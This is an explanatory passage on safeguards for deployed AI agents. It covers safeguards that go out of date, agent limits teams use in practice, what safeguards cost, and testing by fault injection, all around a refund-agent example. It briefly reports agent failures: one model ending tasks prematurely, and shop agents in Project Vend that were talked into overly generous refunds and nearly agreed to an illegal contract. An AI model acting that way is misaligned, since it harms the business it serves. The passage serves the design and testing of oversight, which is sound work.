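### Safeguards that go out of date

Some safeguards make up for a weakness in the model, such as an instruction that reminds the refund agent to convert currencies. Others, such as the cap on refunds, limit the damage from a mistake whatever its cause.

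A remedy for a weakness can become useless when the model changes. Anthropic added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled up. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, so the resets had become what Anthropic called "dead weight." Unneeded resets can also do harm, because each one loses anything that the handover notes omit. After changing models, a company should remove these remedies one at a time and rerun its tests after each removal.

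For a fixed set of tasks, better models may make damage limits unnecessary too. A limit costs about the same however good the model is, but it prevents less loss as the model improves. For instance, the refund reviews prevent $18,000 of loss a month when combined with the holding period. If a new model made a quarter as many extreme errors, the reviews would prevent $4,500 a month and still cost $5,000, so the shop should stop them.

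The argument is weaker if companies give better agents more to do. Suppose a new model makes a tenth as many errors and the shop responds by letting the agent issue refunds ten times as large. The expected loss stays the same, but the worst single loss is ten times as large.

Some evidence suggests that people give agents more freedom over time. Anthropic found that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. On the company's public API, a person had some involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for complex ones. These figures come from one company and do not separate the effects of better models from those of growing trust. They also measure only supervision, which is one part of an agent's access.

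Rabanser and colleagues answer a related objection, that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable anyway. They agree that a perfect model would be reliable, but point out that current models are far from perfect and that equally accurate ones can differ in reliability.

Better models will most likely make some limits unnecessary, but not all of them. If the shop handles 120,000 requests in a year without an extreme error, it can be fairly confident that such errors occur in fewer than one in 40,000 requests. At the same volume, that still allows up to three a year. The shop could reasonably raise its cap if each error would cost $5,000, but not if a single error could bankrupt it.

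### How deployed agents are limited in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents. The main survey figures cover 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these, 68% take at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Human review is the most common way to check whether the output is right. 74% of respondents rely on it, though only 31 people answered that question.

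The teams interviewed limit damage by restricting what their agents can do. One agent investigates software failures but can only read from the live system, and it writes reports for engineers to act on. Other agents can make changes, but only in a sandbox until the changes pass a set of checks. Sixteen of the 20 teams define their agents' workflows in advance. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and that agent works inside a sandbox.

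Pan and colleagues conclude that teams achieve reliability mainly through system design. In their data, teams with working agents limit them tightly and believe that this helps. The study can't establish how much the limits help, because it did not follow teams whose agents failed, and some of those teams may have used the same limits. Many participants also came from the researchers' own professional networks. The figures date from 2025, and teams may allow newer models more steps.

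Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) helps show which safeguards are useful. It describes the second phase of an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop for the company's employees. The shop lost money in the first phase. For the second, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, such as an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

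One of the most effective changes was to make Claudius follow a procedure. It had to look up a new product's price and delivery date before quoting them. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to control Claudius's generosity. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic attributes this partly to the two agents running on the same model and so having the same blind spots. Anthropic never gave Claudius a way to pay suppliers directly, so a person had to make each purchase. That limit still applied when employees talked the agents into bad decisions. For example, both agents were ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that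 US law forbids it.

The experiment changed the models, tools and instructions together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A single case like this is better evidence that a kind of failure can happen than of how often it happens.

Random assignment can show what caused a change, even within one company. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in August 2024. The company randomly assigned 647 workers either to handle all their chats themselves or to supervise an agent on the simpler ones. On the simpler chats, the agent reduced average duration by 16.8% and did not measurably change how often customers had to come back. But ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

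Workers took over about two-thirds of the chats that the agent started. The next table compares each group with similar chats that people handled from start to finish:

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
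| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Takeovers worked well when the agent had reached the limits of its ability, but once customers were frustrated, workers wrote fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues think these takeovers came too late. This part of the study is weaker because frustration was not randomly assigned, and the frustrated customers may have had harder problems. Still, a refund agent should probably pass a difficult customer to a person early.

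### What safeguards cost

A takeover that makes a chat take 19% longer is a drawback, but some delay is acceptable for many agents. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 66% of respondents said their users could wait minutes or longer for an answer.

Some safeguards slow the system down much more than others. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed stored model responses through several versions of a harness and interrupted the actions. Refusing any action without valid authority blocked all 100 unauthorised actions and did not measurably slow the harness. The full version also had a durable log, idempotency keys, protected records and a procedure for finding out after a crash what had happened. It prevented duplicates in all 200 cases in which a crash or repeated request could have caused one, while simpler versions repeated 117. But it handled about a seventh as many actions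 per second as a version with no safeguards. The slowdown would matter less in most real agents, because the test left out the seconds that a model takes to choose each action.

A safeguard can also leave work unfinished. The full harness would not mark an action as complete without a record of it, so when Xu made the record-keeping fail, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved. With the recovery procedure switched off, the harness made no duplicates, but it could not determine what had happened to any of the 100 actions that a crash had interrupted after they took effect. If those actions were a shop's refunds, no one would have been paid twice, but staff would have to look up all 100 by hand. These results come from one unreviewed study of a test system, so another harness could leave a quite different amount of work unfinished.

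Blocking an action is less disruptive when the agent can find another way to do the task. Cursor, the coding-tool company, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and tells the agent why. The agent can often choose a safer action, and only about 7% of chats involve an interruption for the user. These figures don't measure how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

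Limits on an agent's access can stop it from completing some tasks. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent that made about 3,000 tool calls while investigating eight database failures at a large technology company. The author, a company employee who directed the agent, concludes that missing access held it up more than poor reasoning did. Some of that access may have been too dangerous to grant. A company should therefore count the tasks that its limits stop, and decide for each kind whether to widen the agent's access or give the work to a person.

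### Testing safeguards by injecting faults

The refund calculation assumes that the reviewer stops nine out of ten extreme errors and that the holding period recovers 60% of the rest. The shop can test both numbers through *fault injection*, causing faults on purpose to see how the system responds. Doing this in live systems is called chaos engineering, which grew out of tools at Netflix, according to *ReliabilityBench* (2026). *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that can inject faults when an agent queries its model, calls a tool or exchanges messages with another agent.

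Agents cope better with faults that produce an error message. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents on twelve kinds of fault. The agents passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly but fewer than half of those in which it returned bad data. They used fairly weak models, but the difference makes sense, because an agent that receives a plausible false number has no error message to alert it.

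In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) tested two openly available models, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, in three harnesses. They introduced faults based on problems that users had reported in 1,774 open-source tool projects. The faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the larger model did not keep a larger share of its score than the smaller one. More than 90% of the runs still ended normally, so a company that counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage.

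Rabanser and colleagues found that most models coped well with broken tools. The two results may differ because each fault in their tests occurred at random with a probability of 20%, so trying again often helps. In the later study, by Iannillo and colleagues, 91% of the faults were permanent. Some of the lost score was unavoidable because no agent can get the right data from a tool that never returns it. Iannillo and colleagues also warn that their mix of faults is harsher than normal operation, since users tend to report lasting faults more than brief ones.

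For the refund agent, the shop could start with these tests in a copy of the system that moves no real money:

| Fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The payment service pays a refund, but its reply gets lost | The customer receives one refund, and the records show it |
| The order database gives an $80 price as $8,000 | The refund exceeds the cap and goes to the reviewer, who stops it |
| The reviewer does not respond | The refund waits, and the customer receives an explanation |
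| The shop adds wrong refunds to those on hold | Someone finds and cancels at least 60% of them by value |

The tester needs a record of payments that is separate from the harness's own log, because the log may be wrong after a crash. Xu's experiment used such a record to count duplicates. The shop also needs to plant enough errors to estimate the recovery rate. If staff catch 30 of 50 wrong refunds of equal size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 75%.

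Such results go out of date as the agent, its tools and its users change. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) analysed 2,611 scored recordings from an agent that conducts job interviews and estimated that an evaluation of the agent stopped being informative after about five weeks, though the paper calls this figure imprecise. A change of reviewers can also look like a change in the agent. Two reviewers who scored the same groups of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's estimated improvement of 0.53 over five months.

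In their model, if a round of tests costs *c* and the weekly loss from relying on old results grows by *g* each week after a round, the cheapest interval between rounds is about √(2c/g) weeks. If a round costs the shop $2,000 and the weekly loss grows by $250 each week, the shop should test about every four weeks. The formula applies only if the shop acts on the results. Zhang and Esposito show that an evaluation does not reduce a company's losses if the company cannot change its repairs in response.
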